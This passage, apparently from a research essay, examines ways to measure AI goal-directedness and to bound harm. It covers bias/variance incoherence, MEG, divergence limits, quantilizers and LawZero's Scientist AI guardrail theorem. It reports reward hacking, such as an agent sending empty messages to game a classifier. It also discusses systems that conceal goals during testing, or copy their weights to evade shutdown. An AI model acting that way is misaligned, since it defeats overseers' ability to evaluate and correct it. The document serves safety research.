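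In another grid, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one passed a useless key. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. The choice between routes resembles a tie between two self-consistent forecasts, but the comparison is imperfect because the agent may have favoured the route past the key even if the key had not been there. The success rate was 71.4% with the key and 75.5% without it, but with about 100 runs of each kind, that difference could easily be chance.

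### Random errors and systematic ones

A system with a hidden goal should tend to fail in the same way each time, while a system that is merely unreliable should fail in different ways. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure which kind of failure dominates as models grow and tasks get harder. The title comes from co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's "hot mess theory" that more intelligent entities behave less coherently.

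The method asks one model the same question at least 30 times and splits its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much the answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

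Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of the open-weight Qwen3 family. The tasks included GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU (general knowledge), real software bugs, and questions such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. The clearest result was that, on every task, error-incoherence was higher for questions that a model reasoned about for longer.

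Models reason longer about harder questions, so the link between longer reasoning and incoherence could just mean that hard questions produce more random mistakes. To control for difficulty, the researchers split the answers to each question into those with longer and shorter reasoning than the median. The longer half was more incoherent, though about equally accurate. They found the same pattern in attempts to fix software bugs when they compared attempts with more and fewer actions. Even the comparison within each question may partly reflect the multiple-choice format, because a model can argue for more of the answer options in a long chain of reasoning than in a short one.

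Two methods made errors less random. Giving models a larger reasoning budget reduced error-incoherence slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers to the same question worked much better. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same.

The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of both kinds. As the models grew, their remaining errors on easy MMLU questions became more consistent, while error-incoherence on the hardest questions stayed level or rose, though Hägele and colleagues describe this trend on the hardest questions as noisy. Gemma 3, another open model family, showed a similar rise on the hardest questions, but Llama 3 did not.

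In a more controlled experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser, a hand-written program that moved step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables. Each transformer learned from 20,000 of the optimiser's paths, then generated its own from 4,096 starting points. Larger transformers ended closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that the models learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to follow it reliably over many steps.

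This conclusion is narrow. The transformers always chose the likeliest next symbol, so the variance came from their different starting points, not from repeated attempts at one problem. Small transformers tended to get stuck partway, which lowered their variance, so their consistency was a sign of failure. All the transformers were copying a program with the right goal, and the experiment did not test what happens when training also gives a model a slight preference for something else.

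### Why more variance does not mean less lean

Hägele and colleagues summarised their results by saying that failures become "increasingly dominated by incoherence rather than systematic misalignment" as tasks get harder. That describes the proportions of the two kinds of error, but a threshold claim depends on the size of the systematic error. The invented figures below show how far the proportion and size of systematic error can diverge.

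| Bias | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence of one answer | Error-incoherence of the average of 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 60% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 4 | 36 | 90% | 8% |
| 3 | 9 | 81 | 90% | 8% |

Error-incoherence rises from 60% to 90% between the first two rows, although the bias is the same. In the last row the bias is 50% larger, but error-incoherence is still 90%. The size of the bias matters more when a system answers many questions, as the final column shows. Across 100 answers, independent random errors largely cancel but a consistent bias does not, so bias makes up over 90% of the remaining squared error.

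*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a February 2026 post by the LessWrong user RobertM, makes the same objection with the example of a model whose variance is 0.001 and whose bias is 0.000001. Such a model is highly "incoherent", but he sees no reason to rule out that it will coherently pursue goals contrary to his interests. He also objects that the small transformers had a large bias because they lacked ability, which is different from having the wrong goal. He notes that Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell as model size increased on four of five groups of questions.

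One of the paper's researchers replied under the post that the team agreed with some of these points, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they measured. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* on the ICLR website uses "incoherence", which the revised paper replaces with "error-incoherence". A commenter added that in some games the best strategy is to choose at random, so a perfect player would look incoherent.

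Another commenter defended the paper, arguing that if training produced a very capable system with the wrong goal, its failures should be consistent because it would be able to achieve that goal. High variance and low bias would then be some evidence that training had not produced such a system. RobertM answered that a system concealing its goal would look incoherent but friendly during the tests. The defence is reasonable for a system that pursues its goal openly and strongly, but weaker for one with only a slight lean toward a goal, which has low bias by definition.

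Even the bias in these experiments is not the kind of lean that matters for safety. A model may consistently choose the wrong answer to a chemistry question because it has learned a false fact, which doesn't show that it prefers some state of the world. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's average departure from its training objective and the designers' error in specifying that objective. They worry that the designers' error would come to dominate as the other errors shrink, as it would for the weighted tumour classifier.

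*the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another LessWrong post, argues that the variance has three causes. A model may lose track of something it read earlier, fail to look for information it needs, or understand the situation and still choose badly because its values are wrong. The post predicts that lost information causes most of the variance and suggests repeating that information just before the decision to see whether the failure disappears. Its author has not run this test. It would be useful because, of the three causes, only bad values would suggest an unwanted goal.

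### A flaw in the measurement

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026), a paper from October 2026, re-examined the results and found a more basic problem. The main version of the metric combines a model's answers with a geometric mean, which behaves oddly when each answer is a single letter. The combined answer then falls almost entirely on whichever option the model chose most often. If that option is right, the bias is close to zero and the metric counts all the error as variance, however rarely the model errs. In approximate form, with L a constant that cancels out of the ratio,

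bias² ≈ (share of the most common answer − share of the right answer) × L

variance ≈ (1 − share of the most common answer) × L.

Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer, B, the other 40%. Its error-incoherence is 100%, the same as if its mistakes were spread evenly over three wrong options. The metric shows no bias until B becomes the most common answer, so it cannot detect a weaker lean towards B. Even when the model gives B 60% of the time and the right answer 40%, error-incoherence is still 67%.

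The flaw also affects how the metric changes with model size. Larger models' most common answer is more often correct, so the metric can rise simply because they are more accurate. For Qwen3 and Gemma 3, error-incoherence was higher in the largest model than in the smallest. But four alternative measures of incoherence fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family that *An Investigation of Model Coherence* examined.

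The flaw does not undermine every result. In the main experiments on science and general knowledge, Hägele and colleagues asked Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini to give each option a probability, and they scored the software task with ordinary averages. They also report similar trends with the Brier score, which averages answers in the usual way. For the model that is right 60% of the time, the Brier version gives an incoherence of 60% when all mistakes fall on B and 73% when they are evenly spread, so it distinguishes the two cases. The link between longer reasoning and more variable errors is therefore better supported than any claim that larger models become less coherent.

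### Consistent preferences in larger models

Mazeika and colleagues' *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that the preferences of language models become more coherent with scale. This doesn't necessarily contradict the hot mess theory, because "coherent" means something different in each paper. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and measured how well a single utility function fitted the choices. Hägele and colleagues asked a model the same question repeatedly and measured how much its errors varied.

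Both papers could be right about large models, because a model's choices can fit a single scale of value even if it often answers the same question differently. Suppose a model chooses outcome A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% of the time, and A over C 69% of the time. These choices fit a single scale perfectly, since the odds of 1.5 for A over B and 1.5 for B over C multiply to 2.25, which corresponds to choosing A over C 69% of the time. But the model still gives the less common answer to each question 31% to 40% of the time.

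Coherent choices are weak evidence that a model has goals of its own. A forced choice yields an apparent preference even if the model has none, and the wording or order of the options may affect the result. A model could also choose coherently because it has learned what people usually prefer, which a Predictor needs to know to predict well. Larger models should know this better, so their choices would become more consistent with scale even if they had no preferences of their own.

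Fitting a utility function to such choices also doesn't determine the goal weight λ, because a model can rank one outcome above another without losing any accuracy. Researchers could learn more about λ by asking the model for forecasts and varying who it is told will read them.

### How little transfers to a predictor

Results on chat models and agents transfer only weakly to a non-agentic predictor. Developers trained these models to follow instructions and satisfy users, and researchers then gave most of them a goal to pursue. LawZero's design removes both influences. A Predictor may therefore lack a weak goal found in a chat model, and it may be unsafe even if chat models fail to pursue the goals they are assigned.

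The measures would also need changes. Everitt and colleagues' score requires an assigned goal, and accuracy is the only natural candidate for a Predictor. A tester could ask how likely a bank is to fail, how likely a recession is if it does, and how likely it is that both happen. If the Predictor uses what it knows, its third answer should be as accurate as the first two allow. But a Predictor would also pass this test if it overstated every risk and its answers were consistent with each other.

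Splitting error into bias and variance is more promising, because a lean is a kind of bias. The tester would have to compare answers with the honest posterior, which is known only in artificial problems or where there is enough data to estimate it well. The tester would also have to sort the errors by the outcome they favour before adding them up, because squaring the errors removes their direction. For example, if half of 1,000 forecasts of bank failure are five percentage points too high and the other half five points too low, the squared bias is large on every question, but the forecasts do not favour bank failure overall.

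LawZero's design already averages over intermediate statements from the Explainer. If this works like averaging o4-mini's answers, it will make the Predictor's answers more consistent without reducing any bias those answers share. A tester who took consistency as a sign of honesty would then overestimate the Predictor's honesty.

Probes could test whether a Predictor represents the effects of its own answers, but finding such a representation would not be alarming, since the guardrail needs it. The tester would have to change that representation and see whether the Predictor's forecasts changed on questions where the honest answer should stay the same. Arghal and colleagues had difficulty changing an agent's moves this way, even in a small grid, which suggests that a negative result would be hard to trust.

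## Whether a goal-directedness score predicts harm

A blood alcohol limit works because crash statistics connect each reading to a level of risk. A developer can use a goal-directedness score as a safety limit only if the score has the same property, risk calibration, meaning that a given score corresponds to a known probability or size of harm. MEG and the other scores may lack risk calibration even if they rank systems sensibly in one environment.

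### Equal scores and unequal harm

Suppose one program sorts letters and another controls the floodgates of a dam. Each chooses between two options and picks the harmful one 80% of the time, sending a letter to the wrong town or water into a village. Both programs have the same MEG as the mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time, 0.19 nats per choice. If a thousand more people moved into the village, the harm would grow but the score would stay the same, because MacDermott and colleagues designed MEG to ignore the scale of the utility function.

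MEG adds up over decisions, so a letter sorter that makes 1,000 choices a day gets a goal-directedness score a thousand times higher than a dam program that makes one. Dividing by the number of decisions gives the two programs equal scores, but this predicts harm no better.

A score can even drop as harm rises. In CliffWorld, the windy grid with a cliff along its top row, MEG dropped almost to zero as the policies became more random. MacDermott and colleagues did not measure how often agents fell off the cliff, but an agent that moves at random 90% of the time should fall more often than one that does so 10% of the time. If so, the agents with the lowest scores in that experiment came to the most harm.

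A tester can also measure goal-directedness towards the wrong variable. If the choice of floodgate has no effect on the dam's electricity output, the dam program's MEG towards electricity is zero, even though the village floods as often as before. Searching over many utility functions helps only if they cover the right variables. Even then, the result is a lower bound on MEG, so it cannot show that a system's MEG is below a limit.

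Other scores leave out different parts of the risk. Everitt and colleagues score a model relative to its ability, so a strong model that uses half of its ability scores lower than a weak model that uses all of its ability, even though the strong model may do far more harm. Dung's account of agency treats efficacy as a separate dimension from goal-directedness. A system that only presents information for a person to act on lacks efficacy, while one that acts on the physical world without supervision has a lot of it. Dung counts one system as more agentic overall only if it is at least equal on every dimension and higher on some. Many pairs of systems therefore have no overall order, so a single score that ranked them would add an order that Dung's account does not provide.

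### What a limit in nats would buy

A developer could instead limit how far a system's behaviour departs from a baseline known to be harmless. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which takes the logarithm of the ratio between the system's probability of each action and the baseline's, then averages over what the system actually does. The result, in nats, equals the average evidence an observer would get that the system, and not the baseline, produced the behaviour. Developers who train language models with human feedback often penalise divergence from the original model, to keep the new model from exploiting errors in the reward.

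Suppose that an event has probability q under the baseline. The cheapest way to raise it to p leaves everything else in the same proportions and costs

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the approximation p ln(p/q), which holds when p is small but much larger than q. Setting the full formula equal to the limit gives the highest probability the limit allows. The figures below were calculated from the formula and do not come from the paper.

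| Limit on divergence, in nats | Ceiling for a one-in-a-million event | Ceiling for a one-in-a-billion event |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 18% | 11% |
| 4.6 | 38% | 25% |

These are worst cases, which a system reaches only if it uses its whole allowance on one event, but they are still poor guarantees. A limit of 0.01 nats, about a seventieth of the information in a coin flip, lets a one-in-a-million disaster become 1,600 times likelier. Choosing a safer baseline helps little. If an event is a thousand times rarer under the baseline, its maximum probability is only about a third to three-fifths lower, because the allowance needed to make an event likelier depends on the logarithm of its rarity.

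The limit also has to apply to all of the system's decisions combined. If a developer allows 0.01 nats per decision and the system makes 1,000 decisions, the total is 10 nats, enough to raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 76%.

A divergence limit restrains behaviour that is extremely unlikely under the baseline. Kwa and colleagues searched for strings of text that a reward model overrated, and the best string they found had a probability of about e^−1340 under a chat model. Producing it 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13.35 nats from that model. But most disasters can happen in many ways, and the combined probability of those ways is much higher than that of a single string.

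A limit in nats also doesn't limit average harm unless something else rules out extreme harms. Kwa and colleagues prove that if a quantity is heavy-tailed under the baseline, meaning roughly that extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare, its average can become arbitrarily large at an arbitrarily small divergence. They write about reward, but the theorem applies to any such quantity, including harm. Suppose that harm exceeds t units with probability 1/t² under the baseline, which gives an average of 2. Raising the chance of more than a million units from 1 in 10^12 to 1 in 100,000 adds at least 10 units to the average and requires a divergence of 0.00015 nats. Raising the chance of more than a billion units to 1 in 100 million also adds at least 10 units, but requires only 0.0000002 nats. With light tails, the average stays bounded. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested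 appeared to have light tails, but they note that heavy-tailed distributions are common in real-world applications.

A low MEG does not provide even these weak guarantees. No policy predicts a system better, on average, than the system's own probabilities do. Replacing the goal-based policy with those probabilities in the formula for MEG gives the system's divergence from uniformly random behaviour, so MEG can be at most that divergence. But it can be far lower. For example, a mouse that always turns left has a MEG of zero towards the cheese, even though it is certain to turn left 20 times in a row and a mouse that tossed a coin would do so only about once in a million tries.

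The inequality gives an upper bound on MEG without a search over utility functions, but the bound is too loose to be useful. Any system that always gives the same answer to the same question has the maximum divergence from random behaviour, whatever its goals. Random behaviour is also a bad standard of harmlessness, since a dam operator who decided by coin toss whether to open the floodgates would flood the village half the time.

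### A higher divergence with a lower risk

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) instead limits how much likelier each action can become than it was in a trusted distribution, such as the actions experienced human traders take to make money. It ranks those actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction, such as the top 1%, and picks one at random in proportion to the original probabilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. A maximiser told to make money on the stock market might crash the market on the way, whereas a quantilizer could do so only if the trusted traders sometimes do, and then only rarely.

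The guarantee follows from arithmetic that *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states as a lemma. Keeping the top 1% of the distribution multiplies the probability of each action it keeps by 100 and reduces the rest to zero. So no action, and no event that results from the actions, becomes more than 100 times as likely. If the traders would crash the market once in a million choices, the quantilizer would do so at most once in 10,000. The average harm it causes is at most 100 times theirs, even if the harm is heavy-tailed.

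The divergence of this quantilizer from its baseline is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. A system limited only to 4.6 nats of divergence could raise the probability of the same event to 38%, and one limited to 0.01 nats could still raise it to 0.16%, which is 16 times the quantilizer's ceiling. To guarantee 0.01% with a divergence limit, a developer would have to set the limit at about 0.00036 nats. A divergence limit is so much weaker than the quantilizer's ceiling because divergence is an average. Within 4.6 nats, a system can multiply the probability of one event by 380,000 if it keeps everything else in the baseline's proportions. The quantilizer multiplies the probability of every action it keeps by the same factor of 100.

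MEG has the same problem. If the trusted distribution is uniform and the top 1% of actions are equally good and better than all the others, the quantilizer has a MEG of 4.6 nats, compared with zero for the left-turning mouse. A system with a higher score can thus have a lower worst-case risk, so a developer who rejected every system above some score could reject the one with the better guarantee.

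The quantilizer's guarantee depends on how rarely its baseline causes harm. If the traders would crash the market once in 100 choices, a factor of 100 permits a crash every time. The cap also applies to good outcomes. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposes using a generative model of human actions as the baseline, and points out that a random good person is very unlikely to take over the world and also very unlikely to solve quantum chemistry. If the baseline solves a problem once in a million attempts, the top 1% solves it at most once in 10,000.

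MIRI also notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster requires three steps, and the trusted distribution would take each one 1% of the time. The disaster has a baseline probability of one in a million, but a quantilizer that selects the top 1% separately at each step can take all three with certainty. Selecting among whole plans would avoid this, because it could raise the probability of the whole sequence by a factor of at most 100. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but it relies on the assumption that the costs at different steps are independent.

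Carey shows that the limit on average cost holds if the effects left out of the utility function are harms, or are benefits of limited size. If they can also be very large benefits, the trusted behaviour may look fine on average because its hidden benefits offset its hidden harms, and the top 1% may contain the harms without the benefits. In that case only plain imitation has a guarantee, and no quantilizer does.

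Carey tested the method on three games in which the score given to the agent differed from the one that counted. In one, a simulated robot was supposed to hop forward but was rewarded for its average forward lean, and an agent trained to maximise the lean tipped over. The quantilizers beat the maximisers in all three games. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, and only when using the top 1%, and they did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only game of the three where the theory offered a guarantee. Carey's quantilizers were networks trained on recorded human play, so they only approximated the distribution in the theorem. The pinball data consisted of 380 recorded games, so the top 1% was about four games, which is too few to learn the probability of a one-in-a-million event.

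### When the baseline has to be learned

In practice the trusted distribution is almost always a model of trusted behaviour. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a system can stay close to such a model and still diverge greatly from the behaviour being modelled. Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, but the model gives it a probability of 0.5% because the data do not rule it out. The model counts as a close imitation, since the person's divergence from it is tiny. A system that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes takes an action that the person never takes.

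The central theorem concerns an agent that must stay close to an ideal Bayesian imitator of human behaviour. The agent waits for an event that has never happened before and is easy to describe. The imitator has no data on what people do after that event, so it must assign some probability to many simple continuations, including "from now on, maximise the reward". The agent adopts that continuation, and the switch adds to its divergence from the imitator only once. The size of that divergence depends on how long a description the event and the goal need, which developers can barely control. More training data increases it only because the simplest unprecedented events become harder to describe, which happens more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. The theorem assumes an idealised reasoner that no computer can run, so experiments must test whether the result applies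 to real networks.

Cohen and colleagues had the language model Mixtral play a student and trained an agent, starting from the same model, to play the student's teacher. The agent's reward was higher when a small classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. Over a conversation of 256 tokens, the agent's total divergence from Mixtral was limited to 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others. The agents learned to send empty messages, because the student tended to send one back. The classifier rated an empty reply as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward every time. The 20-nat limit let the agent settle into sending empty messages early, and it also switched to single spacing to fit in more replies. Under the 10-nat limit, the agent sent empty messages only some of the time.

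GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of conversations. It rated the original model's conversation better than the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time and better than the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time, and it rated the 10-nat agent's better than the 20-nat agent's 82.3% of the time. Conversations therefore got worse as divergence increased. This resembles a dose-response experiment, but it has only three doses and one setting, the judge is an old language model, and the harm, a sullen teacher, is mild.

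Cohen and colleagues also lengthened the conversations while keeping the total allowance fixed, which lowered the average divergence per token. Empty messages were about as frequent as before with an allowance of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, because more of the conversation took place after the switch to silence. Measuring divergence per token would have made the longer conversations look closer to the original model. Dividing MEG by the number of decisions to make it comparable across tasks could mislead in the same way.

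Cohen and colleagues propose using a more pessimistic imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the trusted person assigns to it, and asks for help with the remaining probability. If the true model is among the plausible ones, limiting an agent's divergence from this imitator limits its divergence from the real person to at most the same amount, so the agent has zero probability of doing anything the person would never do. The ideal version is also impossible to compute, and Cohen and colleagues leave open how to approximate it.

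### What a calibration study would need

MacDermott and colleagues checked whether their score follows a policy's skill and a task's difficulty, and Everitt and colleagues checked whether theirs is consistent across tasks. Neither test measured harm. Work on overoptimisation may be the closest template for a calibration study. Cohen and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) built a "real" reward and a simpler proxy, trained systems on the proxy, and tracked the real reward as the systems diverged from their starting point. Its curve eventually turned downwards. A calibration study would need a similar curve that plots harm against goal-directedness.

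The researchers would have to train a goal into a system themselves to know where it lies on the first axis. They could build a simulated economy simple enough to compute the honest posterior, and train predictors there on accuracy plus λ times the number of bank failures. With λ at zero, the predictor is an honest control. Raising λ in steps produces a series of systems with exactly known goal weights. The researchers should repeat this with several different goals, some involving variables hidden from the people who compute the scores, to find out how often a score misses a goal because nobody thought of it.

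They would then vary each predictor's reach by changing how many simulated depositors act on its forecasts, which requires no retraining. Ten times the reach should cause about ten times as many extra failures if the lean is a fixed error, and closer to a hundred times as many if the predictor uses information about its reach to make a new trade-off for each answer. The researchers would measure harm as the number of failures beyond those that the honest control causes under the same conditions, and would count them without knowing the scores.

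Most importantly, the study must hold out some capability levels, because a developer would use calibration data from existing systems to judge a new and more capable one. The researchers would fit the relation between score and harm on the smaller predictors, publish a prediction for the largest, and only then test it. Five goal weights, four sizes and five training runs per combination give 100 trained predictors. Deploying each at four levels of reach gives 400 deployments, which is feasible with small networks.

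The score would be calibrated if one curve relating it to harm fitted all the deployments, including those of the largest predictor. More likely, each level of reach would need its own curve, and the score would be one input to a risk model, just as blood alcohol and driving experience are both inputs to an estimate of crash risk. If the curves shifted unpredictably with system size, the score could not support a claim about a system larger than those studied.

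The experiment would not show whether the score predicts rare disasters. To be 95% confident that an event happens less than once in a million trials, researchers need about three million independent trials without seeing it. They can run that many in a simulation but not in the world, and heavy tails make it risky to extrapolate from common small harms to rare large ones. A planted preference may also differ from one that arises by accident. Researchers would plant it by rewarding the model for its effect on the outcome, which LawZero's training rules out, so a score that detects planted preferences could still miss the kind a Predictor might have.

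### Scores as warning signs

An uncalibrated score may still be useful. Everitt and colleagues call excessive goal-directedness a "prerequisite" for an AI using unethical or unsafe means to reach a longer-term goal. They note that many ethical principles require only partial goal-directedness. For example, it is fine to pursue money, but not by fraud. If they are right, a rising score shows that one condition for this kind of harm is being met, even if nobody can give the probability of the harm.

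MEG is better suited to raising an alarm than to setting a safety limit, because it gives a lower bound. If a search finds that a preference for bank failures predicts a system's forecasts much better than chance, and the honest posterior does not explain the difference, further searching cannot overturn the finding, so it is a reason to investigate. The most informative comparison is between successive versions of one system, with the variables, environment and number of decisions unchanged. The scores are then on the same scale, so a jump from 0.01 to 0.1 nats per decision needs an explanation whatever the absolute numbers mean.

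Suppose, for illustration, that 100 out of 10,000 candidate predictors have a dangerous lean, and that a test flags 80 of them along with 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones. About 7.5% of the flagged predictors are dangerous, compared with 1% of all candidates, so it makes sense to examine the flagged ones first. About 0.2% of the predictors that pass are dangerous, and whether that is low enough depends on what they will decide and for how many people. In reality a developer would not know these rates, and estimating them would require much of the calibration study that using the score only as a warning sign was supposed to avoid.

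The score also becomes a less reliable warning if developers train against it. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a goal-directedness measure could serve as a training metric, either to increase autonomy or to monitor safety. Monitoring is the safer use. If a developer kept adjusting a Predictor until its MEG fell, this might remove the preference or only move it to a variable that the test leaves out, and the score would be the same either way. To keep relying on the score, developers should therefore reserve some test variables that they never use to train the model or choose between versions.

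## The Scientist AI safety bound, which limits harm instead of goals

If no goal-directedness score tracks the risk of harm, a developer can set the limit on harm itself, as Bengio and colleagues do in their July 2026 safety paper. They ask how much more likely a named harm becomes when the Scientist AI answers questions than when it never answers any. Their theorem bounds the chance that training produces a Predictor that raises the probability of that harm by more than a chosen amount.

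### A limit for each answer and a limit for the whole deployment

The designers first name a harmful event, H, which they can describe in ordinary language. In one of the paper's examples, the system makes itself harder for people to inspect, retrain or shut down, perhaps by copying its weights to an outside server. In another, a single actor gains more than a specified amount of money, computing power or political influence. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of H to people, and admit that a definition of harm that could withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own. They think their definition can be imperfect because only the Guardrail and the safety analysis use it.

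Both limits are in log-odds, which are ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p. A rise of 0.69 doubles the odds, which could take a risk from one in a million to two in a million, or from 50% to 67%.

A single answer must raise the log-odds of H by less than α. Before the system releases an answer, the Guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how likely H is if the answer goes out and how likely it is if nothing does. It withholds the answer if the increase in log-odds is α or more. With α = 0.01, the Guardrail would withhold an answer that raised a one-in-a-million risk to 1.02 in a million.

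The limit on the whole deployment is A_safe. It applies to the difference

a(Q) = log-odds of H if the guarded Predictor Q answers − log-odds of H if the system never answers,

which counts as zero if it is negative. A Predictor is dangerous, by definition, if a(Q) is greater than A_safe. The probabilities in a(Q) come from the honest posterior and not from the Predictor, so a Predictor cannot pass by underreporting the harm it causes.

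The table shows how high the risk could go, according to the honest posterior, if a deployment used up the whole of A_safe.

| A_safe | Risk that starts at one in a million | Risk that starts at 1% | Risk that starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 in a million | 1.1% | 10.9% |
| 1 | 2.7 in a million | 2.7% | 23% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 99.6% | 99.96% |

Like a quantilizer's guarantee, this bound caps the factor by which a risk can grow. A small A_safe therefore keeps a rare harm rare, which a small limit on divergence does not. But the bound applies only to H, whereas a quantilizer's guarantee applies to every event.

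Never answering is a sensible baseline only if silence is safe. If a person in crisis asks a mental-health service for help, silence may be more harmful than answering, and comparing answers against it would then make poor ones look acceptable. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis. The definition also replaces any probability below a small number ε with ε, to keep the log-odds finite. If ε were one in a million, a rise from one in a billion to one in a million would not count as a rise, so designers have to set ε well below any risk they care about.

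### What becomes of the threshold on goals

This definition does not refer to goals. If H is the loss of human oversight, a Predictor that secretly favours bank failures is dangerous only if that preference also weakens oversight. Even a Predictor with no preferences is dangerous if it underestimates the risk to oversight so often that enough harmful answers get past the Guardrail. The same Predictor can be dangerous in one deployment and safe in another, because the definition accounts for how many people act on its answers.

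In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk that came before the theorem, Bengio argued that agentic predictors take up an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors. The July paper makes this argument about dangerous Predictors instead. A developer who accepts the later argument no longer needs to measure λ or decide which variables to include in a MEG calculation.

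In the drink-driving comparison, the paper provides a unit and a limit, both defined in terms of harm. Nobody can compute the honest posterior for a realistic system, so the paper uses the theorem in place of a breath test.

Designers also have to name the right harm in advance. If they define H as "any of the following harms", a common harm would hide a large increase in the probability of a rare one. Suppose H covers a data leak with a probability of 10% and an unrelated pandemic with a probability of one in a million. If the system makes the pandemic a thousand times more likely, the log-odds of H rise by only 0.01. Each rare and severe harm therefore needs its own H and limit.

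The definition counts harm from every cause, including honest mistakes and misuse of correct answers, but the argument that dangerous Predictors are rare is narrower. In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Bengio described the guarantee as covering harm the AI does of its own accord, not harm bad people do with it. Misuse falls under a separate condition, that even a perfectly honest Predictor behind the Guardrail would stay within A_safe.

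### Consequence invariance as a symmetry

The theorem relies on the assumption that training does not favour dangerous Predictors. Consequence invariance, the rule that training must not favour a Predictor because of the effects of its answers, is meant to justify this assumption. The July paper expresses the rule as a symmetry.

A Predictor is consequence-invariant if its answer stays the same when possible futures are relabelled in both the question and the statement it asks about, for instance by swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss. Bengio and colleagues require this for every relabelling that leaves the past alone and preserves the prior probability of every event. They prove that the honest posterior has this property, because it depends only on the prior, which the relabelling preserves, and on the data, which lie in the past. A Predictor that answers 50% to everything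 also has the property, so invariance does not imply accuracy.

Their main example is the wandering number, a random walk in which the forecast sets the chance of a rise. Let b(z) be the amount by which the forecast chance of a rise exceeds 1/2 when the number is at z. Swapping up and down turns z into −z, so a consequence-invariant Predictor must satisfy

b(−z) = −b(z).

This equation forbids steering to 7 from every starting point. But it still allows steering towards 0, and its protection is only as strong as the set of symmetries that the Predictor's query language can express.

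In a variant without the exception for 0, the number moves around a ring, and a random shift at the start makes every position equally likely. Any two positions can then swap labels, so a consequence-invariant Predictor cannot steer towards any position.

These results concern an invariant Predictor. LawZero requires only the training process to be invariant, which is a weaker condition. Training may still produce a Predictor that steers to 7 if it is equally likely to produce the mirror image that steers to −7. On a ring of 100 positions, if the random starting point of training is also neutral, the chance of getting a Predictor that usually steers to one particular position is at most 1%, because all 100 positions are equally likely and no Predictor can usually steer to more than one. The loss of human oversight has no obvious set of equally likely alternatives, so it is unclear how much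 the symmetry protects against it.

Bengio and colleagues argue that an objective that broke the practical rule would also break the symmetry, but they leave the exact relation to future work. They suggest one construction that learns explanations from past data and then stops errors on questions about the future from changing those explanations. They have not analysed whether it meets the formal requirement, and they say one could hardly certify this by testing a trained system from the outside.

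### Deriving the bound

Training reduces a loss, J, which is zero for the honest posterior and positive for every other Predictor. Bengio and colleagues group all possible Predictors into narrow bands by loss. A random network almost never predicts well, so training makes accurate Predictors far more common, whether or not they are dangerous. The useful comparison is therefore between Predictors in the same band, which are about equally far from the honest posterior.

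Two quantities determine the bound. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random. C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training increases that share within a band. The figures below are invented.

| Band | Dangerous share before training | Increase from training | Dangerous share after training | Chance that training ends in this band |
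|---|---|---|---|---|
| High loss | 1 in a million | × 1 | 1 in a million | 0% |
| Medium loss | 3 in a million | × 5 | 15 in a million | 10% |
| Low loss | 2 in a million | × 10 | 20 in a million | 90% |

The chance that training yields a dangerous Predictor is 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 20, or 19.5 in a million. The bound multiplies the largest share before training by the largest increase, even though the two come from different bands. This gives 3 × 10, or 30 in a million.

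The general proof has the same steps. The chance of a dangerous Predictor is the sum, over all bands, of the chance of ending in the band times the dangerous share there. Each share is at most C_bad × R_shell, and the chances of the bands add up to 1, so

P(training yields a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

This holds at every step of training, so it covers a Predictor that developers deploy before training has converged.

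The inequality is useful only if C_bad is much smaller than 1/R_shell. If R_shell is one in a million and training can multiply the dangerous share by a million, the bound is 100%. Formally, the paper requires only that C_bad be finite and that training reach no set of Predictors that had zero probability at the start. This requirement is easy to satisfy because no share can exceed 100%, so with a finite number of bands some finite factor is always large enough. The safety argument therefore depends on the sizes of C_bad and R_shell, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice.

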